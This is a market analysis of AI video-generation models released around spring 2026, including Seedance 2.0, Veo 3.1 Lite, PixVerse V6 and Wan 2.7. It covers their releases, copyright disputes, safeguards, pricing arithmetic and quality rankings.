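At launch, ByteDance let users put real people into videos if they verified their identity or had legal permission, but it suspended the use of real people as references after celebrity likenesses spread. Its Japanese subsidiary announced changes to stop users from making videos of Disney characters, Ultraman and other protected properties, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026).

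Well-known creators in China also criticized the model publicly, including Tim, the presenter of a popular video channel. The reseller 302.AI wrote that such criticism had "more or less" led ByteDance to postpone the API. This is 302.AI's interpretation, not an explanation from ByteDance, but it fits the slow release that followed.

On March 17, two members of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Democrat Peter Welch and Republican Marsha Blackburn, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, urging the company to shut the model down immediately, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'* (2026).

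### From invited clients to open sale

Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud-computing business in China, published API prices on March 4, but at that point only ByteDance's own teams and a first group of invited companies had access. One of those companies was a leading business that turns comics into animation.

In late March, about ten days after the senators' letter, ByteDance then opened Seedance 2.0 to consumers outside China by adding it to CapCut, which reportedly has 736 million monthly users on mobile devices. Only paying customers in some regions could use it. By the time *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* appeared, the release covered Southeast Asia, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East, Japan, the United States and parts of Europe.

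The API opened on different dates for different customers, so some reports give April 2 and others April 14. At an event in Wuhan on April 2, Volcano Engine opened a public test for businesses. Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Officially Opens with 120 Trillion Tokens as a Base* (2026) reported that businesses could now pay by usage, because Volcano Engine had dropped a minimum commitment on the order of ten million (presumably yuan). New customers still faced limits on how many requests they could run at once and could not use real faces or their own virtual characters.

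April 14 is the better date for the start of worldwide API sales, because BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business for foreign customers, began selling the API abroad that day. On the same day, Volcano Engine opened it to individuals as well as businesses.

Volcano Engine published its prices almost three weeks before OpenAI announced Sora's closure, so ByteDance had already decided to sell the API. OpenAI's exit therefore doesn't explain why ByteDance entered the market, though it may have brought in more customers or hastened the April opening. CnTechPost presented that opening as a chance for ByteDance to win market share after OpenAI's retreat.

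By then, Volcano Engine had also reported that makers of films and short dramas had cut production costs by 70 to 90 percent compared with traditional methods. These are a seller's figures about its own customers, with no list of projects or budgets to support them. The company also named uses in stage effects for China's Spring Festival Gala, advertising, and footage of physical interactions for training self-driving cars.

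### Safeguards in CapCut and the API

CapCut refuses input images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters, and puts an invisible watermark in the clips it makes. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* noted that it was unclear whether these safeguards also applied when people used the model through another company's API. This matters because a developer's software sends requests straight to the model without passing through CapCut, so images are blocked only if ByteDance builds a block into the API or the reseller adds its own.

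CnTechPost reported that API customers could complete an authorization for a person's face in the service's control panel or choose from more than 10,000 ready-made virtual people. This looks like a partial return of the real-person feature, with permission required. Clips from the overseas version carry a visible watermark and C2PA content credentials, a standard label that records how a file was made.

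CnTechPost described these labels as a way to prevent infringement, but like the labels on Sora's clips, they only identify a video as AI-made. So while ByteDance was known to block copyrighted characters in CapCut, it was less clear whether it did so in the API.

The dispute with the studios eased over the summer. On August 17 the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and for Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. ByteDance had released Seedance 2.5 by then, and Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reported that the company said newer versions of its models had stronger protections. The joint announcement, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), also credits the newer models with "continued advances in IP protections".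 Rivkin, who had told ByteDance in February to cease its infringing activity, praised "constructive engagement".

The agreement is narrower than that change of tone suggests. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* noted that the parties had not readily shared specific details. The announcement mentions no payment or licence, and it does not say whether the studios have dropped their claims about training. It names TikTok, the TikTok joint venture in the United States, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others". BytePlus and Volcano Engine may be among those others, but they aren't named, so the position of API customers is uncertain. The actors' union was not a party to the agreement.

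MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported in October that ByteDance must face a lawsuit alleging that it scraped YouTube videos to train AI models. The report names MagicVideo, another ByteDance video generator, and not Seedance, but a ruling could still matter for Seedance if it clarifies how a company may collect video for training.

### What a second of video cost

Volcano Engine's launch price was 46 yuan, or about $6.67, per million video tokens. CnTechPost put a 15-second clip at about 308,880 tokens. The clip therefore cost

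46 × 308,880 / 1,000,000 = 14.2 yuan,

which is 0.95 yuan per second, or about 14 US cents.

The reseller Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.0 Text-to-Video* publishes the formula for the number of tokens:

tokens = height × width × (seconds of video supplied + seconds of video produced) × 24 / 1,024.

The 24 is evidently the number of frames per second. A standard 720p picture, 1,280 by 720 pixels, uses 21,600 tokens per second, which costs 0.99 yuan at 46 yuan per million tokens. CnTechPost's total works out to 20,592 tokens per second, exactly what the formula gives for a picture of 1,248 by 704 pixels, so ByteDance probably based its example on this slightly smaller frame. The two results differ by about 5 percent, and both fit the "about 1 yuan" per second that many reports quote.

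The rate for editing an existing video was lower, at 28 yuan per million tokens, but editing was not cheaper because the formula counts the length of both the supplied video and the finished one. A customer who edits a ten-second clip and gets ten seconds back pays for 20 seconds' worth of tokens. At the full rate that would cost 18.9 yuan, twice as much as generating ten seconds from text. The lower rate reduces it to 11.5 yuan.

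There is a plausible technical reason for the discount too, since the model has to read the supplied footage but doesn't have to create it. Atlas Cloud's own prices follow the same pattern. It reduces its token rate by 39 percent whenever a customer supplies a video, almost exactly the difference between 46 and 28 yuan. This suggests that the lower rate applies to any request that includes video, even if the user only wants the model to imitate a camera movement. At 20,592 tokens per second, three typical requests for a ten-second clip would then cost:

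| Request | Seconds counted | Yuan per million tokens | Total cost in yuan | Yuan per finished second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10 | 46 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Edit of a ten-second video | 20 | 28 | 11.5 | 1.15 |
| Text plus a three-second reference video | 13 | 28 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

By this formula, attaching a short video makes a clip cheaper than using text alone, unless ByteDance applies a minimum charge. The saving disappears once the attached video is about two-thirds as long as the finished clip.

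Higgsfield, an American video service that resells Seedance 2.0, charged 30 cents per second for 720p video with sound from the standard model and 24 cents for Seedance 2.0 Fast. Atlas Cloud, another reseller, lists the standard model at about 24 cents per second. The two resellers' prices for the standard model are roughly 1.7 to 2.2 times Volcano Engine's list price in China. ByteDance soon raised prices in the Jimeng app and introduced a cheaper version called Seedance 2.0 Mini.

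## Google's launch of Veo 3.1 Lite on March 31

Google launched Veo 3.1 Lite on March 31, 2026, lowering its starting price for developers from 15 cents per second of video to five. The earlier price was about a cent more than ByteDance's Chinese list price for Seedance 2.0. Veo 3.1 Lite had fewer features than the rest of the Veo 3.1 family, but Google's own tests suggest that its clips were about as good as those from the next model up.

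### What Google added to the Veo 3.1 family

*Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) announced the first two models in the family, Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast, for developers on October 15, 2025. Both generate sound with the picture. In January 2026 Google added 4K output, which has four times as many pixels as 1080p.

Lite generates video from text or a still image, in landscape (16:9) or portrait (9:16), at 720p or 1080p. Clips last four, six or eight seconds. Those at 1080p must be eight seconds long, according to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, so a developer who wants a four-second clip at that resolution has to pay for eight seconds and trim it. Users can also supply the first and last frames and have the model fill in the movement between them. The model always generates sound with the video.

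Lite lacks 4K and what Google calls extension, which lets the larger models continue an earlier Veo clip using its last second. Lite users can partly reproduce this by using the final frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, but a still picture doesn't show how fast anything was moving or capture what a voice sounded like. Google's documentation is contradictory about whether Lite accepts reference images. One row of its specification table marks them "n/a" for Lite, while another gives the required length for Lite clips that use them.

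Other limits apply to the whole family. Google has tested the models only with English prompts. A clip takes between 11 seconds and six minutes to arrive, depending on how busy the service is, and Google deletes it from its servers after two days. Every clip carries SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content. If Google's filters block a clip, the customer doesn't pay for it.

Google released Lite on March 31 through the paid tier of the Gemini API, its main API for AI models, and through AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Google Cloud customers, who use the same models through a separate service then named Vertex AI, got Lite on April 2, according to the release notes in Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI*.

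Lite was a preview on both services. The two older models were also previews on the Gemini API, but Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1* lists them as generally available since November 17, 2025, and gives May 4, 2027 as their earliest possible retirement date. It gives no such date for Lite. Preview status mattered that spring because on March 3 Google Cloud gave customers still using the preview versions of Veo 3.1 and Fast 30 days, until April 2, to switch to the stable ones.

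### How Lite compares with Fast

Google published nothing on launch day about how the three tiers differed in quality, as The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half* pointed out. Eight days later it compared Lite with Fast in a model card, a short document that describes a model and its tests. The card, Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), reports that Lite won 54.6 percent of text-to-video comparisons on 1,000 prompts and 47.2 percent of image-to-video comparisons on 646 prompts.

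On the usual Elo scale, those rates correspond to a lead for Lite of about 32 points in text-to-video and a deficit of about 20 in image-to-video. If each prompt produced one independent verdict, the margins of error are about three and four percentage points, respectively. On that assumption, Lite was slightly better than Fast at text-to-video, and the image-to-video result is compatible with a tie.

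It is odd for a seller's cheapest model to match or beat one that cost three times as much. One possible reason is that Fast was more than five months old when Lite came out. Google DeepMind did not explain how it made Lite cheaper. The card states only that Lite builds on Veo 3 and refers readers to that model's card for the architecture, training data and evaluation method.

The comparison is also limited. Google tested its own model and gave only an overall win rate, so a buyer can't tell whether Lite is better at motion and worse at speech. Win rates don't measure how many clips are usable, because two models can split the votes evenly while both fail on the same difficult prompts. Google published no comparison between Lite and the standard Veo 3.1, which costs eight times as much at 720p. Vercel, which resells the models, describes the standard version as "the quality ceiling of the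 family" and advises developers to test Lite on a sample of their own prompts before committing to it.

### Prices and the April 7 cut

Google announced at the launch that it would also cut the price of Fast on April 7. The table gives prices in dollars per second of video with sound, from Google's price lists of March 26 and May 10. The last two columns show the cost at the 720p price of one eight-second clip and of an app's monthly output of 10,000 such clips, or about 330 a day.

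| | 720p | 1080p | 4K | One clip | 10,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $0.05 | $0.08 | not offered | $0.40 | $4,000 |
| Fast, before April 7 | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.35 | $1.20 | $12,000 |
| Fast, from April 7 | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.30 | $0.80 | $8,000 |
| Standard | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $3.20 | $32,000 |

At 1080p the monthly bill would be $6,400 with Lite, $9,600 with Fast at its new price and still $32,000 with the standard model.

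Some sources list these prices incorrectly. Android Authority reported Fast's old rates, 15 cents for 1080p and 35 cents for 4K, as the new ones. AI Studio labelled Lite's price as five cents per video instead of per second. A developer who was charged 40 cents for one eight-second clip complained on Google's forum, in *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*. Someone replied, promising to look into a clearer label.

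Google advertised Lite as costing "less than 50%" of the price of Fast. At launch this was true at 720p, where Lite cost a third as much, but not at 1080p, where it cost 53 percent as much. After April 7 it was not true at either resolution, because Lite cost exactly half as much as Fast at 720p and two-thirds as much at 1080p. The Decoder was still repeating the claim in mid-April.

Google cut Fast's price by a third at 720p, where Lite competed with it most directly, by a fifth at 1080p and by a seventh at 4K, which Lite doesn't offer. By May 10 the older Veo 3 Fast cost the same as Veo 3.1 Fast. Google said it wanted to let more developers build video into their products. It probably also wanted to keep Fast worth buying, since few developers would pay three times Lite's price for clips of similar quality unless they needed 4K or extension. The standard model stayed at 40 cents, so its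 price at 720p went from 2.7 times Fast's to four times.

### Who the cheap tier was for

Google aimed Lite at companies whose software makes video in bulk. *Introducing Veo 3.1 Lite and a new Veo upscaling capability* (Gupta, 2026) recommended the standard model for final production cuts, Fast for ordinary production work, and Lite for high-volume apps and quick experiments. Vercel suggests animating product catalogs. A shop with 10,000 products could make a four-second clip of each for $2,000 with Lite, or $16,000 with the standard model.

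For such customers the cost per usable clip matters more than the list price. At 720p, Lite costs less per usable clip than Fast if its share of usable clips is more than half of Fast's. Before April 7 that threshold was a third. Compared with the standard model, the threshold is an eighth. ByteDance's evaluators found that 54 percent of the standard model's clips followed the prompt acceptably, so by that measure Lite would be cheaper than the standard model if seven in 100 of its clips did.

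That calculation leaves out the cost of checking the clips. If a person paid $30 an hour needs one minute to judge each clip, checking adds 50 cents to every attempt. An attempt then costs 90 cents with Lite and $3.70 with the standard model, so the standard model is about four times as expensive instead of eight. An app that sends clips to its users unchecked avoids this cost, but its users see the failures.

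Developers can also combine the tiers. Ten drafts with Lite and one final version with the standard model cost $7.20 at 720p, against $32 for ten attempts with the standard model. However, the final version will be a new clip, not a sharper copy of the chosen draft. Developers can set the seed, the number that determines the random noise, but Google warns that even this doesn't guarantee the same result twice. They can therefore use Lite drafts to test the wording of a prompt, but not reliably to choose a performance.

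Developers have two ways around this. They can give the first and last frames of a good draft to the standard model, which keeps the start and end of the shot but not the movement in between. Or they can keep the draft and enlarge it. When Lite reached Google Cloud, Gupta also announced a tool that raises existing videos to 1080p or 4K, whether they came from Veo, another AI model or a camera. This would give Lite users the 4K output that the model lacks, but at that point Google offered the tool only in a private preview.

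At launch, ordinary users could use Lite through Flow, Google's app for making AI videos, but could not choose it in the Gemini app. Flow charges five credits per clip to subscribers to Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, and ten to everyone else. The charge is the same for four seconds as for eight, so unlike developers, Flow users save nothing by making shorter clips.

### Whether Google was responding to OpenAI

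News reports treated the launch as an answer to OpenAI's decision a week earlier to close Sora. Li, in *Google commits to video generation, announces Veo 3.1 Lite*, pointed to the end of Google's post, where the company promised that its commitment to making video generation available to developers "doesn't stop with the release of Veo 3.1 Lite." Logan Kilpatrick, who works on AI Studio at Google, wrote "Video's here to stay", a phrase that Li attributed to unnamed people at the company. Google's post didn't mention OpenAI or Sora, but the reassurance would probably have been unnecessary if OpenAI had not just left the market.

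Google could not have built Veo 3.1 Lite in a week, so the model itself was not a response to OpenAI's announcement that it was closing Sora. A low-cost tier also fitted what Google was already doing. On March 3 it had released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost version of its language model for high-volume use. On March 24 Google Cloud told customers to move from older Veo models to Veo 3.1. It almost certainly prepared that notice before it learned of OpenAI's announcement, which came the same day.

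It is harder to judge whether Google changed its prices during that week. Its price list of March 26, two days after OpenAI's announcement, still showed Fast at 15 cents and did not include Lite. The list would have looked the same whether Google had settled the new prices in February or was still debating them.

Losing a competitor normally gives a company less reason to cut prices. If Google was reacting to OpenAI, it was more likely trying to win the developers whom OpenAI had left without a replacement. There is some support for this, since Lite was a product for developers and the new 720p price of Fast, ten cents per second, matched what OpenAI charged for Sora 2. But ten cents is a round number that Google could have reached on its own, and Lite was an awkward substitute for Sora because it could not make the ten-second clips that OpenAI's customers were used to, or extend a shorter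 one.

Chinese competition would explain the price cuts at least as well. The Decoder wrote that after Sora's closure, Google's serious competition came mainly from China, and it singled out Seedance 2.0 for its higher quality. Seedance 2.0 was also already slightly cheaper in China than Veo 3.1 Fast.

Google may also have wanted to save computing power. Ultra subscribers could already generate clips with Fast without using credits if they accepted a lower priority in the queue. In April Google added the same option for Lite, and The Decoder reported that Google would withdraw the free Fast option on May 10. If Lite takes less computing power to run, as its price suggests, moving these users to Lite would reduce the cost of clips that brought in no extra revenue. Google would have had this reason to release Lite whether or not OpenAI kept Sora open.

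## PixVerse V6, Wan 2.7 and other releases around April 1

PixVerse V6 and Alibaba's Wan2.7-Video came out within days of Veo 3.1 Lite. Both made clips almost twice as long as Lite's and offered functions that it lacked. Alibaba had another video model, HappyHorse-1.0, which topped a blind ranking before customers could buy it.

### PixVerse V6

PixVerse V6 makes clips of up to 15 seconds at 1080p with native audio. It works from text, a still image or references, and has a transition mode that fills in the movement between two pictures.

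PixVerse put most emphasis on camera control. Users direct the camera in the prompt with film terms such as "pan" (turning it sideways), "tilt" (turning it up or down) and "tracking shot" or "follow shot" (moving it along with the subject). In its guide to the model, PixVerse also advertises fast first-person shots. Tech Jack Solutions reported more than 20 camera controls in its headline, but that number doesn't appear in PixVerse's launch statement.

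PixVerse V6 can produce several shots with matching sound from one prompt. PixVerse's example is a product advertisement, which would otherwise need separate editing and audio work. V6 can also put legible text into the picture in English, Chinese and other languages, which would help a company making the same advertisement for several countries.

The launch also included a command-line interface, a tool that people use by typing commands. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work the same way, so they can use it too. An agent building a shop's website could request a clip of each product and place the files on the right pages. The interface is more a convenience than a new ability, because a coding agent can also write a program that calls any company's API.

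Any customer can check the length, resolution and functions of V6, but PixVerse published no measurements to support its claims about quality. It announced "measurable improvements" in camera work and character performance, and said that faces held their expressions better from frame to frame and that collisions looked more realistic. ByteDance, by contrast, had published scores for Seedance 2.0, including some that it lost. PixVerse did admit that V6 was weak at precise control of direction in complex scenes and at consistency when the space around the camera changes a lot.

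The guide calls V6 "No.2 globally" without naming a ranking. It also says V6 offers stronger visual effects than Seedance 2.0 "at the same price", but its price table lists V6 as considerably cheaper.

### The four Wan 2.7 models

Wan2.7-Video is a set of four models that developers call separately. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors* gives a range of two to 15 seconds for the whole set, at 720p or 1080p. The more detailed Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation and editing models* shows that two of the four stop at ten seconds:

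- **Text-to-video** makes clips of up to 15 seconds, with sound that the model invents or that the user supplies.
- **Image-to-video**, also up to 15 seconds, starts from a picture or continues an existing clip. Users can also set the last frame.
- **Reference-to-video**, up to ten seconds, keeps people and objects the same across scenes. According to Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-r2v*, it accepts up to five images and videos in any mixture and can imitate a voice from a recording.
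- **Editing**, up to ten seconds, changes an existing video according to written instructions.

Setting the last frame is useful when a clip has to end on a particular picture, such as a product facing the camera, or lead into the next scene. Otherwise, users have to keep generating clips until one happens to end in the right place. In one example from Alibaba Cloud's *Image-to-video 2.7*, a user supplies two seconds of video and a final picture for a scene in which a man opens a wooden box and recoils in horror. The model generates the ten seconds in between.

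Alibaba also says the system can rewrite a character's dialogue, match the lips to the new words and keep the original voice. It published no test results for this or for the "over 50 refined emotional expressions" it advertises.

Runpod, which rents out graphics chips, dates the release to April 7. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan video editing API reference*, last updated on April 3, includes a record of an editing job from that day, so the models were already running by then.

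The same manual describes automatic checks on customers' requests and finished videos, with a specific error for suspected intellectual property infringement, but doesn't explain how strict the checks are. A visible "AI-generated" label is optional and off by default, whereas Google watermarks every Veo clip.

### Making, continuing and editing a clip

Suppose a customer wants ten seconds of a detective arriving at a crime scene, in a coat that a clothing brand has supplied. The scene is adapted from an example in Qianwen's *Text-to-video*, a guide on an Alibaba site for developers. The job takes three requests:

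1. The customer asks the text-to-video model for five seconds and writes the shots into the prompt with their timings. From zero to three seconds the detective walks down a rainy street at night in a black trench coat, and from three to five he enters an old building. The model adds the sound.
2. The customer sends that clip to the image-to-video model with a picture of the detective holding a clue, to serve as the last frame, and sets the total length to ten seconds. The model generates the missing five.
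3. The customer sends the ten-second clip to the editing model with a photograph of the brand's coat and an instruction to replace the black one. A setting keeps the original sound.

Alibaba bills this job for much more than ten seconds because, when a customer continues a clip, it charges for the whole result, including the part the customer supplied. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan image-to-video API reference* describes a three-second clip continued to 15 seconds and billed as 15. For editing, Alibaba charges for both input and output, as ByteDance does. Qianwen's *General video editing* says input is free, but the sample record in Alibaba Cloud's manual shows a five-second edit billed as ten seconds.

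The order of the steps therefore matters. Changing the coat before continuing the clip means editing five seconds instead of ten:

| | Seconds billed if the coat changes last | Seconds billed if the coat changes second |
|---|---|---|
| Generate five seconds | 5 | 5 |
| Continue to ten seconds | 10 | 10 |
| Change the coat | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 25 |

With the cheaper order, the last-frame picture has to show the new coat, and the continuation has to reproduce it correctly. The totals also hold only if every step works the first time. If four in five attempts are usable at each step, the customer will pay for an average of about 44 seconds in the first order and 31 in the second.

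Describing the right coat at the start and generating all ten seconds at once would be even cheaper, but the model might not reproduce a particular brand's coat from a description, and a new attempt would give a different performance. Editing lets the customer replace the coat and keep a performance that already works, which Veo 3.1 Lite users could not do.

### Whether Alibaba released the weights

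Alibaba had not released the weights of Wan 2.7 by August 2026, although some pages say it had. In its announcement, Alibaba mentioned only its own services: the cloud platform Model Studio, the Wan website and the Qwen app. Runpod checked Wan's official page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and found weights only up to Wan 2.2. Atlas Cloud reached the same conclusion about Alibaba's repositories in August.

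The mistake was easy to make because Alibaba had released the weights of earlier versions. Alibaba (2025) released four Wan 2.1 models for download in February 2025, and Wan (2025) announced the weights of Wan 2.2 on July 28. Both versions came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. According to AI Central, they had more than 30 million downloads between them. Alibaba then offered Wan 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only through its API. More than 100 developers supported a request on GitHub for the Wan 2.5 weights, without success.

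Sellers of AI video nevertheless described Wan 2.7 as open. Cliprise's *Wan 2.7 Video Suite Is Here* told readers they could download it under Apache 2.0. PonPon's *WAN 2.7* said both that the weights were already on GitHub and that they would follow in four to eight weeks, in line with Alibaba's "established release pattern", which Alibaba had already broken twice. Both pages list 27 billion parameters, the same number as the open Wan 2.2, so they may have copied an older specification.

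ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to Chinese developers' need to earn money from their models. That is much harder with open weights, because any company with suitable chips can sell the same model. Sellers then compete almost entirely on price and speed, and the price tends to fall toward the cost of running the chips. Customers can also rent a chip and run the model themselves.

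Runpod, for example, sells a five-second Wan 2.2 clip for 30 cents, and also rents out an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card that can run the model, from 34 cents an hour. At those rates, customers save money by running Wan 2.2 themselves if the card finishes a clip in less than 53 minutes, not counting their own time or any hours when the card sits idle. If Runpod charged much more for the clip, customers would have a reason to rent the card instead.

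An open model also limits what companies can charge for closed models of similar quality. Wan 2.2 did little to hold down the prices of the spring releases because its standard versions make silent clips of about five seconds. An open Wan 2.7 could have done much more, since it has sound, 15-second clips and editing. By keeping it closed, Alibaba avoided competing with cheaper copies of its own product.

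Open weights would also have protected developers from a closure like Sora's, because a company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

Alibaba has continued to release some model weights. On August 7, 2026, it released an open model that animates a character using the movements in another video. A day earlier, it had begun public testing of a closed successor to Wan 2.7. Atlas Cloud interprets the split as deliberate, with Alibaba charging for its main generators and giving away specialized tools that keep outside developers using Wan.

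### HappyHorse-1.0

In early April, an anonymous model called HappyHorse-1.0 appeared on Artificial Analysis' Video Arena and overtook Seedance 2.0. Alibaba said on April 10 that it had made it. Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026) reported that the model ranked first for silent video and tied with Seedance 2.0 for video with sound.

Later that month, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* found HappyHorse ahead in three of Artificial Analysis' four categories: text-to-video with and without sound, and image-to-video without sound. Seedance 2.0 led in image-to-video with sound, by a margin that implies it would win only about 52 of every 100 votes. Arena placed Seedance 2.0 narrowly first in text-to-video and image-to-video, but labelled both models' results preliminary.

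HappyHorse's high rank was of little use to customers at first, because the model was still in closed testing. Machine Heart's *Alibaba’s HappyHorse-1.0 Tops AI Video Generation Leaderboard* expected the API around April 30. Until then, developers could see that voters liked the model's clips, but they couldn't try it on their own prompts or build a product on it. The anonymous entry did let Alibaba test the model's picture and sound against its rivals, and later brought the company a good deal of free publicity.

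HappyHorse and Wan came from different Alibaba teams. DiffSynth-Studio's *Wan* attributes the older Wan series to a team in Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, while Caixin attributes HappyHorse to the AI Innovation Division of Alibaba Token Hub, a business group Alibaba set up in March. Lv and Chen's *China's Alibaba Token Hub Is Behind Mysterious New AI Video Model HappyHorse* reported that the division was exploring new ways for people to interact with AI and planned further products. Alibaba soon presented HappyOyster, which generates 3D environments that users can steer in real time.

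So Alibaba was selling one set of models with many functions and preparing to release another model that had done better in blind votes. Having two teams was a hedge, since one could succeed where the other failed, and it suggests that Alibaba was willing to spend heavily on video just as OpenAI was giving it up. But Alibaba also had to pay to develop two overlapping products while computing power was scarce.

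It made Wan's future harder for customers to judge, because a developer who adopted Wan 2.7 in the first week of April learned in the second that Wan's owner had another model at the top of the rankings. PonPon claimed on its page that Wan 2.7 had entered Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking in first place, far ahead of HappyHorse, but the other reports put HappyHorse and Seedance 2.0 in the top two positions.

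### How the releases compare

Three of the models on sale that spring had much in common, and Veo 3.1 Lite was the exception:

| | Seedance 2.0 | PixVerse V6 | Wan2.7-Video | Veo 3.1 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds, or 10 with references or editing | 8 seconds |
| Highest resolution | 720p | 1080p | 1080p | 1080p |
| Native audio | yes | yes | yes | yes |
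| Several shots from one prompt | yes | yes | yes | not advertised |
| References | up to 9 images, 3 videos and 3 sound clips | yes | up to 5 images and videos, plus a voice | unclear |
| Editing existing video | yes | not advertised | yes | no |
| Continuing a clip | yes | not advertised | yes | no |

Sound no longer set any of these models apart, since even Google's cheapest model had it. Xie Siyuan, an investor quoted by Lv and Chen, said that the leading generators' basic abilities had gradually become similar and that companies now competed on computing power, data and speed of improvement.

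The three larger feature sets served people who wanted a finished scene. Several shots in one clip save some of the editing, references keep an actor's face the same from scene to scene, and an editing model lets them fix a mistake without starting again. The table lists each company's features, not how well they work. Seedance 2.0 takes the most references but still had trouble keeping several characters consistent.

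Google left most of these features out of Lite and sold short clips cheaply. That suited its intended customers, such as shops animating their product catalogs, which have little use for recurring characters. But PixVerse offered more features in V6 at nearly the same price per second for 720p video with sound, so Lite's low price did not depend on leaving them out.

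## Prices and quality compared as of April 2026

In April 2026, Veo 3.1 Lite had the lowest list price of nine video models sold to developers by the second, at five cents per second for 720p video with sound. The standard Veo 3.1 cost eight times as much, but viewers in blind votes only slightly preferred it. They clearly preferred Seedance 2.0, which cost about a third as much as the standard Veo.

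### Prices per second

Companies quoted their prices in dollars per second, yuan per second, yuan per million tokens, or credits. The table converts them all to dollars per second for 720p video with sound. It includes only prices from the companies that made the models.

| Model | Dollars per second | Seller and date |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 0.05 | Google, from March 31 |
| PixVerse V6 | 0.06 | PixVerse, early April |
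| Wan 2.7 | 0.10 | Alibaba Cloud in Singapore, mid-April |
| Sora 2 | 0.10 | OpenAI, until September 24 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.10 | Google, from April 7 (0.15 before) |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.126 | Kling AI, late April |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.14 | Volcano Engine in China, from March 4 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 0.30 | OpenAI, until September 24 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.40 | Google, throughout |

TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026) gives the same price for Seedance 2.0 as the table. TechNode converted ByteDance's 46 yuan per million tokens to $6.40 and CnTechPost converted it to $6.66, but this difference in exchange rates changes the price per second by only about half a cent.

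Alibaba Cloud's price list for *wan2.7-t2v* gives Singapore prices of 0.733924 yuan per second at 720p and 1.100886 yuan at 1080p. At about 7.34 yuan to the dollar, these convert to round amounts of 10 and 15 cents, so Alibaba evidently set the prices in dollars. In Beijing, the same model costs 0.6 yuan per second at 720p, or just under nine cents.

PixVerse's price is the hardest to determine because it depends on how the customer buys credits. One second of V6 at 720p with sound uses 12 credits. PixVerse advertises a price of 5.3 cents per second, based on a rate card where 45 credits cost 20 cents. The table uses six cents, based on the rate of 200 credits per dollar in PixVerse's developer price list. But the plans on that list provide fewer credits per dollar. A customer who buys $10 worth of credits pays 12 cents per second, one on the $100 plan pays eight, and one on the $6,000 plan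 pays 6.7. V6's advertised price was therefore close to Lite's, but a small developer would have paid more than twice Lite's price.

Kling AI listed a price of 12.6 cents on a page it last checked on May 29. The price was probably the same in April, because CostBench's *Kling API Pricing Change* (2026) recorded an official range of 8 to 17 cents on April 23. That range fits Kling's prices for 720p and 1080p, which run from 8.4 cents without sound to 16.8 cents with it.

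Resellers' prices varied much more. OpenRouter's *ByteDance* (2026) listed Seedance 2.0 on April 15 from $7 per million tokens, or about 15 cents per second, which was close to ByteDance's own price. Higgsfield charged 30 cents. OpenRouter's *Alibaba* (2026) offered Wan 2.7 at Alibaba's own price of 10 cents. Novita AI charged 25.2 cents for Kling 3.0 at 720p with sound, twice Kling's own price. A comparison that takes one model's price from its maker and another's from a reseller can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

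Comparing prices for different resolutions, or for silent clips and clips with sound, causes errors just as large. Digital Applied's *Three AI Video Models, Three Buyers* (2026) reported a 17-fold spread in prices, from three cents for silent video from Lite on Google Cloud to 50 cents for higher-resolution video with sound from Sora 2 Pro. On a like-for-like basis, the spread was eightfold. The article also gives 50 cents as the price of 1080p, but OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro* lists 50 cents for 1,792 by 1,024 pixels and 70 cents for full 1080p.

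### The prices PixVerse quoted

PixVerse promoted V6 with a comparison of its own. Product Hunt's *PixVerse V6* (2026) lists V6 at $4.80 per minute, Kling 3.0 at $13.44, Sora 2 Pro at $18.00 and Veo 3.1 at $24.00, and credits the numbers to Artificial Analysis as of April 2. Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) copied Artificial Analysis' prices four days later, and only the one for Kling is the same:

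| | PixVerse's figure per minute | Per second | Copy of April 6, per minute | Makers' price per second for 1080p with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixVerse V6 | $4.80 | $0.08 | $5.40 | $0.102 |
| Kling 3.0 | $13.44 | $0.224 | $13.44 | $0.168 |
| Sora 2 Pro | $18.00 | $0.30 | $30.00 | $0.70 |
| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | $0.40 | $12.00 | $0.40 |

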